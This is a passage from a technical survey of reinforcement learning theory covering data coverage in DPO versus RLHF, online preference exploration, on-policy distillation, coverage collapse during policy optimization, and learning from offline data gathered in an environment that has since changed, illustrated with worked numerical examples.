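In language model fine-tuning, the environment's transitions are already known, because the next state is the text so far plus the token the model has just written. Researchers therefore usually treat a whole response as a single action in a contextual bandit. Which responses are good still has to be learned, and coverage matters because a dataset gives information only about the responses it contains and others like them.

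In this setting a prompt x arrives, the model π writes a response y, and the response has a reward r(x, y). Training starts from a reference model π_ref, and the usual aim is to maximize

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL(π, π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π itself writes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two models are the same and infinite if π ever writes something that π_ref never would. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference, and such regularization can also be a condition for purely offline learning to succeed. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

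### Learning from comparisons

Developers collect comparisons because few people could write down a formula for a good answer. The reference model writes two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of these choices, assumes that y beats y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))), where r is the reward. A response whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons give information only about differences in reward.

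Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model on the scores minus the KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Under this penalty, the best policy for any reward satisfies r = β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, so every policy implies a reward function. DPO uses only the fixed dataset and trains the policy so that its implied rewards best predict the recorded choices.

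*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO and RLHF need different coverage. Early work had described the two methods as equivalent because they come from the same objective and use the same comparisons. DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below some constant for every policy π. This is the one-step form of all-policy concentrability. RLHF needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, a condition called KL-ball coverage.

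### A response that DPO never saw

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A half the time and B half the time, and never writes C, so the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B. A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The best policy then writes A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time.

With this reference model, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). A policy that outputs A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90% has the same ratio as the best policy, so it fits the comparisons equally well. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even under the stronger assumption that the implied rewards of A and B are each accurate to within, say, 0.1. The policy can still output A 66% of the time, B 24% and C almost 10%. Since the reference never outputs C, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

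Real language models give every response some probability, so the loss is finite. If the reference model produces C once in a million responses and C has a reward of 0, the policy that gives C almost 10% probability scores about 1.1 below the best policy. The dataset would typically need hundreds of thousands of comparisons to include C even once.

RLHF handles C differently because its policy multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(r̂/β), where r̂ is the reward model's score. If the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 5, the policy still produces C less than once in 10,000 responses. A score of 20 would make C the most common response, so the theorem must assume that scores never exceed some limit R′ in absolute value. Developers often clip or normalize scores already, whereas DPO's implied rewards have no natural limit.

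With this limit, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most 2R′/β. Its loss is at most of order C_KL × √(error of the reward model on the data), where C_KL is the largest ratio π/π_ref for any policy within that divergence. For DPO, the same bound holds with the global coefficient in place of C_KL. The global coefficient is a million in the example because some policy always outputs C.

How much smaller C_KL is depends on the problem. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 from the reference can still give 10% probability to a response that the reference writes about once in ten billion times, so Song and colleagues assume that C_KL is moderate. The RLHF policy's ratio to the reference is at most e^(2R′/β), which is 7.4 when R′ = β = 1 but about 2 × 10^17 when R′ = 1 and β = 0.05. The advantage over DPO is therefore reliable only when the KL penalty is fairly strong.

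They conjecture that RLHF can fail when the data cover only the optimal policy, because a KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. Explicit pessimism would be enough, but the known algorithm for it is computationally intractable.

### When DPO is right about an unseen response

The function class can make up for missing responses, as it did for Hy-Q's transfer coefficient. Suppose a reward model must be linear in two features, and B lies exactly halfway between A and C. The true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only A and B. The learner finds that B is better than A by 4.5 and infers that C is better than B by the same amount. From a uniform reference with β = 1, DPO then raises C from 33% to 99%, which is correct. (Song and colleagues give this example with the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make A the best response.)

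In the process, DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the dataset, including the one that annotators preferred. Several groups had observed this in practice and found it puzzling. A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features showed the same pattern, with both DPO and RLHF raising the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When the responses shared no features, DPO still shifted probability to unseen responses, but without any information about which were good.

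### HyPO and its results in 2024

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO. At every update, the current model generates new responses. HyPO uses them to estimate the model's KL divergence from the reference model, then subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the DPO objective. It requires neither a reward model nor labels for the new responses.

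They tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of posts to summarize, with two small Pythia models, and on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are chat benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 1.4 billion parameters, win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Same model, KL from reference | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
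| TL;DR, 2.8 billion parameters, win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Same model, KL from reference | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench, average score | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the figures matter mainly as a test of the mechanism. KL divergence fell, as the theory predicts. The chat results are harder to interpret because HyPO also penalized long responses in those experiments, and training took 18 hours instead of three. On TL;DR, HyPO still had a lower win rate than published results for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage does not explain all of RLHF's advantage.

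### Sampling without new information

"Online" has an unusual meaning in this result, because RLHF and HyPO sample responses from the model during training but no annotator sees them. The samples therefore add no information about human preferences to the original comparisons. Both methods use them only to estimate averages that could be calculated exactly from the model's probabilities, given unlimited computing time.

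Song and colleagues describe such a calculation, which discards every policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds 2R′/β, then minimizes DPO's loss over the rest. This procedure gets the same kind of guarantee as RLHF under KL-ball coverage and needs no new labels. The separation is therefore between two classes of algorithms, and does not show that a learner needs to explore. If C were the best response and shared no features with A or B, neither RLHF nor HyPO could find that out. The learner would face the same problem as in a two-armed bandit with records of only one arm.

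### Asking for new comparisons

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study learners that collect new labels by choosing two responses in every round for an annotator to compare. Such a learner can still fail for a very long time if it chooses the wrong pairs.

In one example, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0. VPO, an optimistic algorithm from earlier work, measures rewards relative to a fixed benchmark, here a policy that mostly generates the good response. If the good response doesn't come up at the start, VPO favors the other two because how they compare with it is still uncertain. VPO therefore generates those two and gets a comparison between them. This doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how they compare with the good response, so VPO keeps choosing them. With probability at least 16%, its loss stays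 at 0.5 or more for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest possible reward. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 240 million rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from the reference model does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the reference model almost always writes a response with reward 0, and two other responses have rewards of 10 and 8. These would beat the reference model's response 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. Comparing the two directly would take far fewer, because the better one would win 88% of the time.

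Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the current policy, so the benchmark improves as the policy does. They prove that regret over T rounds grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for small β, and that it depends only polynomially on the other parameters. The proof covers a bandit without prompts, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. The analysis therefore explains which comparisons are informative but gives no useful guarantee for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible responses.

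New comparisons can also build on expert demonstrations. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced BRIDGE, which first imitates an expert and then asks for comparisons only between policies that behave much like the imitation. With n demonstrations and T rounds of comparisons, its regret is at most of order

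√T × [√ln(1 + T/n) + 1/√(n γ)],

where γ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits anything. For T = 1,000, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the left-hand term in the brackets from 0.83 to 0.10.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that an expert's records hardly reduce regret, because that finding was for a learner that isn't told whether its data come from an expert. BRIDGE assumes that the demonstrations come from the optimal policy, so it can discard every policy that behaves differently. Macuglia and colleagues proved and tested their result for small decision processes and simulated robots, not for language models.

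### Imitating an expert that the student cannot copy

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the expert. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns from a fixed set of the expert's responses. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses, and the expert computes the probability that it would have written each one. On-policy distillation often works better, and the classical explanation is that small imitation errors build up over a long sequence of steps.

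Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found a different cause, the student's inability to represent the expert's policy, which applies even with a single step. When the expert was a reinforcement-trained version of the student's own model, supervised fine-tuning matched the expert on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation was neither better nor faster.

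When the student cannot represent the expert, they proved a lower bound for every offline imitator. Let π\* be the best policy the student can represent and C_e the largest ratio of π\* to the expert's policy. For any learner with N demonstrations, there are problems where the expected loss is at least a constant times

min(1, C_e × log|Π| / N),

where |Π| is the number of policies the student can represent. The expert and π\* both get the maximum reward on these problems.

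The proof uses an expert that the student mostly can't imitate. Suppose there are 20 equally likely prompts, and 99.9% of the expert's responses to each one are excellent answers that the student can't produce. The student can give only two plain answers to each prompt, one of them right, and the expert gives the right one the other 0.1% of the time. C_e is then 1,000. A dataset of 2,000 demonstrations contains about two plain answers, so the student has to guess for most prompts, and its expected loss is about 0.45. It takes 72,000 demonstrations on average to see the right plain answer for every prompt.

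An online student generates one of the plain answers and queries the expert for its probability. The probability is either 0.001 or 0, and either value reveals which answer is right. The student needs only one query per prompt, or an average of 72 queries in total if the prompts arrive at random. It would need the same number if the expert gave plain answers one time in a million.

This is a difference in information, because the demonstrations don't determine a good student policy. But it doesn't require adaptive exploration. Zhang and colleagues prove their online guarantee for a learner that takes all its responses from the base model (the student before training) and queries the expert about each one, so it could prepare all its queries in advance. The important difference is that the student's side chooses the responses instead of the expert.

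The guarantee has three conditions:

- The base model must cover π\*. The number of queries grows with the ratio of π\* to the base model, which replaces C_e. In the example, this ratio is 2 if the base model picks between the plain answers at random.
- The score that the learner computes from the expert's probability must have a known limit. The logarithm, which on-policy distillation normally uses, has no such limit when the expert's probability is close to 0.
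- The expert's preferences must not mislead the student. Write the score as α × reward plus a remainder, ignoring anything that depends only on the prompt. Among student policies whose average score is within ε of the best, the remainder may favour none over π\* by more than δ. The loss in reward is then at most (ε + δ)/α.

The last condition can fail even with an excellent expert. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, responses are points in a plane and earn a reward if their vertical coordinate is positive. The expert's points scatter around (−2, 2). A student that can only centre its points on the vertical axis imitates the expert most closely at (0, 2) and earns the reward 97.7% of the time. Another student, restricted to the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, imitates the expert most closely at (0, 0) and earns it 50% of the time. This second student can get closer to the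 expert's vertical coordinate only by moving further from the expert's horizontal coordinate, which doesn't affect the reward.

The choice of expert made a similar difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Distillation from one 7-billion-parameter expert raised the student's score on competition mathematics from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another expert of about the same size raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound was lower for the expert that produced the larger gain. This supports the explanation, but the estimate cannot be used to choose an expert in advance because it relies on the students' rewards measured after training.

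### How pre-training determines what sampling can find

Online imitation thus depends on the base model's coverage, as does any method that rewards good answers the model writes itself. The base model gets this coverage from pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how well pre-training provides this coverage.

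Their measure is the coverage profile. For a policy π that answers well and a model π̂,

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N, for responses y written by π.

The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of good responses that the model writes at most 1/N times as often as π does. It measures how often the model's probabilities fall far below π's, whereas concentrability measures only the worst ratio between them. Chen and colleagues proved that the coverage profile determines the success of Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With on the order of N samples, the loss is roughly Cov_N, and for some tasks it cannot be much lower.

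Two models can have the same KL divergence but different coverage profiles. Suppose every prompt has one right answer, which π always gives. The first model gives it 5% of the time on every prompt. The second gives it 10% of the time on nine prompts in ten and 0.01% of the time on the rest. The average of ln(π/π̂), the KL divergence that pre-training reduces, is 3.0 for both. With 100 samples per prompt, the first model finds the right answer for 99% of prompts and the second for only 90%. At N = 100, Cov_N is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

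KL divergence also grows with the length of the text, but Chen and colleagues proved that coverage hardly depends on length in one class of simple models. With H tokens per response and n training examples, KL divergence in these models can be at least H/(4n) with a probability of 25%. From the general bound Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e) alone, one would therefore expect Best-of-N to need exponentially many samples for long responses. More generally, coverage improves faster with more data than KL divergence does.

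For example, if one outcome of a coin flip has a probability of 0.001 and never appears in 500 training examples, the fitted model gives it a probability of 0. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model misses one response in a thousand. In the general proof, a model that failed to cover many of the training responses would predict them so badly that maximum likelihood would have chosen another model.

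All this assumes that the model class can represent the source of the training text, and that the text contains good answers. If only 10% of the text's responses to a kind of question are right, the guarantee still holds, but with ten times the samples and up to ten times the error. If none are right, good prediction does not help. Lower prediction error also does not reliably mean better coverage. In an experiment on finding paths in graphs, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

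### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Good coverage at the start of reinforcement learning can be lost later, because the model's own policy determines which responses it tries. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure response coverage as the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the model's probability of writing a best response. This is the expected number of attempts needed to get a best response, so lower is better. Best-of-N sampling from a base model with coverage C_base returns a best response with probability 1 − ε after about C_base/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors.

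REINFORCE, which PPO and many other language model algorithms build on, can do far worse. Each update adjusts the model in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. For any ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues constructed a bandit where C_base is at most 6, yet the best response becomes exponentially rare during training. The number of updates needed to stay within ε of the best reward is therefore exponential in 1/√ε. This happens even with exact gradients, so it is not caused by a lack of samples.

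For example, suppose a base model gives the best answer, with reward 1, one time in six. Half the time it gives a good answer with reward 0.9, and otherwise it gives one of a thousand equally likely wrong answers with reward 0. REINFORCE changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The good answer's logit rises more than the best answer's because the good answer is three times as common. An update with a learning rate of 0.2 raises the average reward from 0.617 to 0.621 but lowers the probability of the best answer from 16.7% to 16.6%. As the good answer becomes more common, the best one becomes rarer and its logit rises more slowly.

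A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent coverage from collapsing. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the best, and a weak penalty has little effect until after the collapse. Huang and colleagues point out that DPO with fresh responses and a fixed reference is prone to the same problem.

Their remedy is to reset the reference to the current policy at regular intervals, with a strong penalty each time. If the learner solves each round's problem exactly, it multiplies every response's probability by e^(ηr) and rescales, where η is the inverse of the penalty's strength. This factor depends only on the reward, so common answers get no advantage. In the example, one round with η = 1 raises the best answer's probability from 16.7% to 22.5%. After t rounds, the loss is at most ln(C_base)/(ηt), so with C_base = 6 and η = 1, 18 rounds are enough to get within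 0.1 of the best reward.

If each approximate solution is sufficiently close to the exact one, the final loss after T rounds is at most ln(2C_base)/(ηT). For most prompts (at least 76% when T = 25), every policy along the way also generates a best response at least half as often as the base model did. Huang and colleagues used this result to analyse simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind the Kimi models. For one version of PPO, the number of updates is at most of order C_base/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the features and rewards.

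Coverage collapse affects some classes of algorithms but not others, since Best-of-N solves the hard bandit with a few samples. The guarantees for complete algorithms apply to models that adjust only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and the analysis treats each response as a single unit. The guarantees also depend on C_base. If the base model gives a best answer once in a billion attempts, resets preserve that probability, but the bound on the number of samples still includes a factor of a billion.

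## Offline data from an environment that has since changed, 2024 to 2026

The guarantees so far assume that the data come from the environment in which the policy will run. But simulators are only approximations, and old logs describe customers, prices or machines that may have changed since. Suppose the reward for staying in Right in the two-state process has fallen from 0.75 to 0.15 since the data were collected. Switching at the start now earns 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.17 on average, while staying earns 0.25. A learner that relies on the old data still switches. More old data only make its estimate of the old reward more precise, and pessimism doesn't help, because its penalty shrinks as the amount of data grows.

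Most of the theory assumes that the rewards stay the same and only the transitions change. This loses little generality, because an action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 is equivalent to one that leads to a state with reward 1 with that probability.

### Small changes that old data cannot reveal

In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied a learner that has records from an old environment and can explore the new one. They counted only transitions from the new environment as samples. They measured the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the two environments in the probability of any set of next states.

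Suppose this distance can be as large as α for every state and action. Qu and colleagues proved that if α is at least 48ε/H², the learner needs at least a constant times H³SA/ε² new samples in the worst case. Up to logarithmic factors, the best online algorithms need no more than that even with no old data. For H = 10 and ε = 0.02, a possible change of 1% is enough to make the old data useless by this measure.

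The proof uses small bandit problems like those in the lower bound of Xie and colleagues. In each bandit state, all the actions were equally good in the old environment, but one is now slightly better than the others. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the distance between the environments is only 1%, yet even unlimited data from the old environment doesn't show which action has improved, so the learner has to test them all.

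The old data can still provide a good starting policy. By a standard argument, the best policy for the old environment loses at most about H²α in the new one. If α is below ε/H², that policy is good enough and the learner needs no new samples. The lower bound applies once α reaches 48ε/H², so changes that can cancel the benefit of the data are not much larger than changes too small to matter.

### How HySRL finds the changed parts

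The changes in this proof get smaller as the required accuracy rises, which is why they are so hard to detect. Qu and colleagues rule them out by assuming separability: the transitions for each state and action are either exactly the same as before or differ by at least β, and the learner knows β. They also assume that for every state and action, some policy reaches it with probability at least σ at some step. Their algorithm, HySRL, then works as follows:

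1. Explore the new environment without regard to rewards. In each episode, run the policy that leads to the greatest remaining uncertainty about the transitions. Stop when the estimated transition probabilities for every state and action are within β/4 of the truth.
2. Compare these estimates with those from the old data. Mark a state-action pair as changed if the two are more than β/2 apart.
3. Run an optimistic algorithm that uses the old records for unchanged pairs and only new records for changed ones. Its exploration bonuses are then large only where the environment has changed.

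The threshold in line 2 works because each estimate is off by at most β/4. The two estimates for an unchanged pair are then at most β/2 apart, while those for a changed pair are unlikely to be closer than that. Suppose β = 0.4 and the probability that switching reaches Right has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. If the estimates are 0.78 and 0.45, they differ by 0.33, which is more than β/2 = 0.2, so HySRL discards the old records of switching.

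If B is the set of changed pairs, HySRL needs about

H³|B|/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

new samples. The second term is the cost of detection, which does not depend on ε. When detection would cost too much for the accuracy required, HySRL ignores the old data and learns online.

With H = 10, S = 100, A = 20, σ = 0.1, β = 0.4 and 50 of the 2,000 state-action pairs changed, detecting the changes takes about 12.5 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, HySRL needs 13 billion samples in total, compared with 20 billion for online learning. At ε = 0.001, HySRL needs 62.5 billion and online learning needs 2 trillion. In this example, HySRL saves a large share of the samples only when the policy must be very close to optimal.

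The theorem also requires the old data to contain many records of every state-action pair, not only of the pairs a good policy uses. If a pair has too few records, HySRL can treat it as changed and explore it again.

Separability is plausible when a change is local and abrupt, such as a new wall in a building that a robot has already mapped. It is much less plausible for customer behaviour, which may drift slightly everywhere. Qu and colleagues tested a wrong value of β in a grid world with 16 states, setting it to 0.45 when the true changes were between 0.05 and 0.4. HySRL's performance fell only a little, and it still outperformed an online algorithm. This suggests that the method tolerates some error in β, but a result from such a small grid is weak evidence for larger problems.

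### When a different arm has become the best

Other work assumes a known maximum size for the change instead of a minimum. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies problems whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, such as a mixture of known simulators in unknown proportions. It assumes that the distance between the old and new weights is at most a known value Δ.

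They give an example in which the data cover the old optimal policy perfectly but hardly help in the new environment. It is a bandit with three arms and K new rounds. With K = 10,000 and Δ = 0.4, the average rewards are:

| Arm | Old environment | New environment | Share of old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% |

The gap between arms 1 and 2 is 1/√K, which is 0.01 here. Arm 3 used to be the best, so C\* was 1 in the old environment. Arm 1 is now the best, and the learner has to tell it from arm 2 without any records of either. If it pulls each 5,000 times, the difference between their average rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the gap. The learner would pick the wrong arm about 16% of the time, and its pulls of arm 2 would already have added 50 to its regret. Its regret is therefore of order √K, or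 100, even with a billion records of arm 3.

The change is only part of the problem, because Huang and colleagues had shown that an expert's records do little to reduce worst-case regret even in an unchanged environment. If the environment had not changed, a pessimistic learner could have chosen arm 3 and been right immediately, which is the main advantage of having an expert's records. After the change, the same choice adds 0.1 to regret each round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

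Uniform coverage restores the benefit if the change is also small. Uniform coverage requires the old policy to have visited every state and action at every step with at least some fixed probability. The features must also be informative enough for the data to determine all the weights. Ignoring constants and problem-dependent factors, K^1.5 old episodes and a Δ of at most K^(−0.75) then reduce regret from order √K to order K^(1/4).

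For K = 10,000, this means a million old episodes, a Δ of at most 0.001 and a regret of about 10 instead of 100. In the three-arm example, a million old records spread evenly over the arms would let the learner estimate the gap of 0.01 between arms 1 and 2 to within about 0.001, so it could rule out arm 2 before its first pull. It might still confuse arms 1 and 3, but with Δ = 0.001 they would differ by only 0.00025, so confusing them would add at most 2.5 to the regret over all the rounds.

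Better coverage can partly compensate for a larger change in the environment. In Zhang and Sinclair's bound, halving how well the data cover the least-explored direction of the feature space also halves the size of the change that can be tolerated. Their simulations with five states and ten actions showed a similar relationship. They also tested an algorithm that merged old and new records as if nothing had changed. When the change was small, the algorithm's regret first rose as the old dataset grew, because it became confident in slightly wrong estimates. Its regret fell again only for very large datasets. When the change was large, the algorithm did much worse than learning online.

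### Bounds that allow any pattern of change

In *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dropped both separability and the assumption that every state is easy to reach, for problems with few states. The environment may change slightly everywhere, but the learner must know an upper limit ν on the change for each state and action. They measure the change as the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

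The exploration algorithm, MIN-UCB-VI, calculates two optimistic estimates of each action's value, one from the new records alone and one from the old and new records together. The pooled estimate adds Hν times the share of old records to allow for the change in the environment. Both estimates are very likely to be at least as high as the true value, so the algorithm can safely use the lower one.

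Suppose H = 10, ν = 0.02 and an action has 10,000 old records. With H/√N as a simple allowance for sampling error from N records, the total allowances are:

| New records | New records alone | Old and new records together | Smaller allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Together |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Together |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.17 | New alone |

The old data help at first, but the algorithm stops relying on them once it has enough new records. A second algorithm, MAX-LCB-VI, produces the final policy. It calculates two pessimistic values in the same way and uses the higher one.

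With N old and K new episodes, the loss of the final policy is at most of order

H × min{ √(SA/K), Hν + √(S / (N/C\* + K/A)) },

where ν is now the largest limit for any state and action. C\* compares what the new optimal policy does in the new environment with what the old data contain. In the three-arm example it is infinite, because the records lack arm 1. Zhang and Sinclair had left coverage of this kind for future work. If nothing has changed, the formula gives the exchange rate that earlier tabular bounds had suggested, A/C\* new episodes for each old one.

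A changed environment adds H²ν to the loss, and collecting more old episodes does not reduce this term. For example, with H = 10, S = 100, A = 20, C\* = 20, a million new episodes and 100 million old ones, the bound is 0.45 without old data and 0.045 with old data from an unchanged environment. At ν = 0.004, a change of 0.2% in total variation, the extra term is 0.4 and the advantage of using old data almost disappears. Such a small change can have this effect because its effects can add up over the steps.

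Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when C\* is at least A. For regret, their upper and lower bounds still differ by factors of H.

Old data are often more useful than the worst case suggests, because some conclusions still hold after the environment changes. If an action used to be 0.5 worse than the best and the change can shift this gap by at most 0.1, the old records still rule the action out. Ignoring the horizon, the regret bounds include a factor of (1 − shift/gap)², so an old record of this action is worth 64% of what it would be without a change. For a gap of 0.125 the figure is 4%, and below 0.1 the record is worth nothing.

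As with biased bandit records, when no limit on the change is known, a learner can't gain from old data without risking a worse result than online learning. Wu and colleagues also give a version for this case that tries several values of ν and learns which works best. Its regret bound can be H√(SA) times the online bound, or about 450 times in the example.

### Adapting a pretrained value function

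Developers often keep a pretrained model but not the data it was trained on. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies a learner whose only input from offline training is a Q-function, called the reference. The reference may be wrong because the environment has changed, the old data had gaps, or the function class was too simple.

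Their lower bound shows that in linear MDPs with d features, a learner whose reference is nearly correct everywhere can still need on the order of H³d²/ε² episodes, the same as the best online algorithms. This holds whenever the required accuracy ε is below a constant times the reference's largest possible error.

In a bandit with 20 arms, one arm might have a mean reward of 0.55 and the others 0.50, while the reference assigns 0.50 to all of them. The reference is never wrong by more than 0.05, but it contains no information about which arm is best. The learner can stop immediately if a loss of 0.05 is acceptable. Otherwise, it has to explore as though it had no reference.

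The reference does reduce the exploration needed if its errors are large and confined to states and actions that are hard to reach. Li and Zhang assume that each reference value is either exactly right or wrong by at least β, and that every policy has at most probability ρ of encountering a wrong value at any given step. Their algorithm, O2O-LSVI, keeps a lower and an upper bound on every optimal value. When both bounds are within β/2 of the reference value, that value must be exactly right, so the algorithm uses it instead of the optimistic upper bound.

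Suppose the reference gives a switching probability of 0.65 in the original two-state process, β is 0.4, and the bounds on the true value are 0.50 and 0.80. The true value is then within 0.15 of 0.65, which is less than β, so it must be 0.65. The learner therefore doesn't have to narrow the interval to its target accuracy.

O2O-LSVI's bound on the number of episodes is that of LSVI-UCB, a standard online algorithm, multiplied by ε/β + ρ or 1, whichever is smaller. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.02, this factor is 4.5%. But LSVI-UCB's bound is about dH times the best online bound, so with ten features (d) and ten steps (H), O2O-LSVI's bound is still about 4.5 times the best online bound. A reference can therefore improve this type of algorithm, but the theorem guarantees an advantage over the best online method only when ε/β + ρ is below about 1/(dH).

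The condition on ρ is also stricter than it looks because it applies to every policy. If the reference is wrong about one action in a state that every episode visits, some policy takes that action every time, so ρ is 1 and the guarantee offers no saving. The condition fits problems where the errors depend on chance, such as a maze where the reference is wrong only for rare starting positions.

It is unrealistic to expect a trained network to be exactly correct elsewhere, so Li and Zhang also allow a small additional error in every value of the reference. This adds at most about H times that error to the bound on the average loss. With H = 10 steps and an error of 0.001, the added term is about 0.01, and further episodes do not reduce it. In their experiment on a small linear MDP, O2O-LSVI had 15.6% less regret than LSVI-UCB.

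## The 2026 proof that covering the optimal policy is not enough offline

In 2022, nobody knew whether realizability of Q\*, Bellman completeness and a small C\* were enough for an offline learner, as they were for Hy-Q in environments with low bilinear rank. Song and colleagues gave a three-state example, but existing pessimistic methods can solve it, so it did not settle the question.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that these conditions are not enough. They constructed problems with a class of four functions and a C\* of 2 in which every offline learner needs at least on the order of

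(1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²)

records to get within ε of the best policy on average. Here S is the number of states, and Δ is the value gap, the smallest difference in any state between the optimal values of the best and second-best actions. S can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small, so no guarantee can depend only on C\*, the horizon, ε and the size of the function class.

### Two routes that look equally good

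Each episode has three steps. At the start, the learner chooses between actions u and v. One of them gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other gives the same reward with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group contains half of the middle states. A middle state has only one action, which gives no reward and leads from group A to a final state, Risky, or from group B to another, Safe. The rewards at the last step are:

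| Action | Reward in Safe | Reward in Risky | Appears in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The better of x and y | 0 | 1 | No |
| The worse of x and y | −2 | −2 | No |

The learner doesn't know whether u or v leads to Safe, whether x or y is better, or which middle states belong to which group. The best policy takes the route to Safe and plays z there, for an average total reward of 1.5 + Δ.

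The dataset consists of separate transitions. Half of the first-step records contain u and half contain v. The middle states appear equally often, and the two final states also appear equally often, always with action z. Each state-action pair the best policy visits therefore appears in the data half as often as it does under that policy, so C\* = 2.

The function class has two candidates for the first step, one that favours u by Δ and one that favours v, and two for the last step, one for each possible better action. The middle step needs only one function, which assigns 1 to every state, because Safe and Risky both have an optimal value of 1. One step of dynamic programming from either last-step function gives this middle function, and another step gives one of the two first-step functions. The class is therefore complete without any information about the groups.

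But Risky is worth 1 only to a learner that knows whether x or y is better. Guessing between them earns −0.5 on average, so z, with a reward of 0, is better. An offline learner should therefore play z in both final states, which earns 1 in Safe and 0 in Risky. It then has to find out which first action leads to Safe, and the wrong choice lowers its return by 1 + Δ.

### Why a thousand records may be too few

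Suppose there are a million states and Δ = 0.01. The first-step rewards give one clue, since the action that leads to Safe has an average reward of 0.51 instead of 0.50. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/Δ² = 10,000 records.

The learner can get the answer faster by using the middle states. If one record shows u leading to a middle state and another shows that same state leading to Safe, the learner knows u is right. But as in the planted-state problem of Foster and colleagues, the function class gives every middle state the same value, and such matches are rare until the number of records for each step approaches √S = 1,000.

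With 300 records for each step, the learner finds a match only about 9% of the time. Otherwise it has to rely on the average rewards, which favour the right action about 57% of the time. It chooses the wrong action about 39% of the time overall, giving an expected loss of about 0.4.

The proof makes this argument precise by comparing the distribution of datasets when u leads to Safe with the distribution when v does. Without repeated middle states, and apart from the small difference in rewards, the two are almost identical. For n records per step and m states per group, Liu and colleagues obtain an expected loss of at least

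½ × (1 + Δ) × (1 − 6n²/m − 4Δ√n).

In the example, this guarantees a loss of at least 0.25 with up to about 96 records per step. The direct calculation shows that the number of records actually needed is several times higher.

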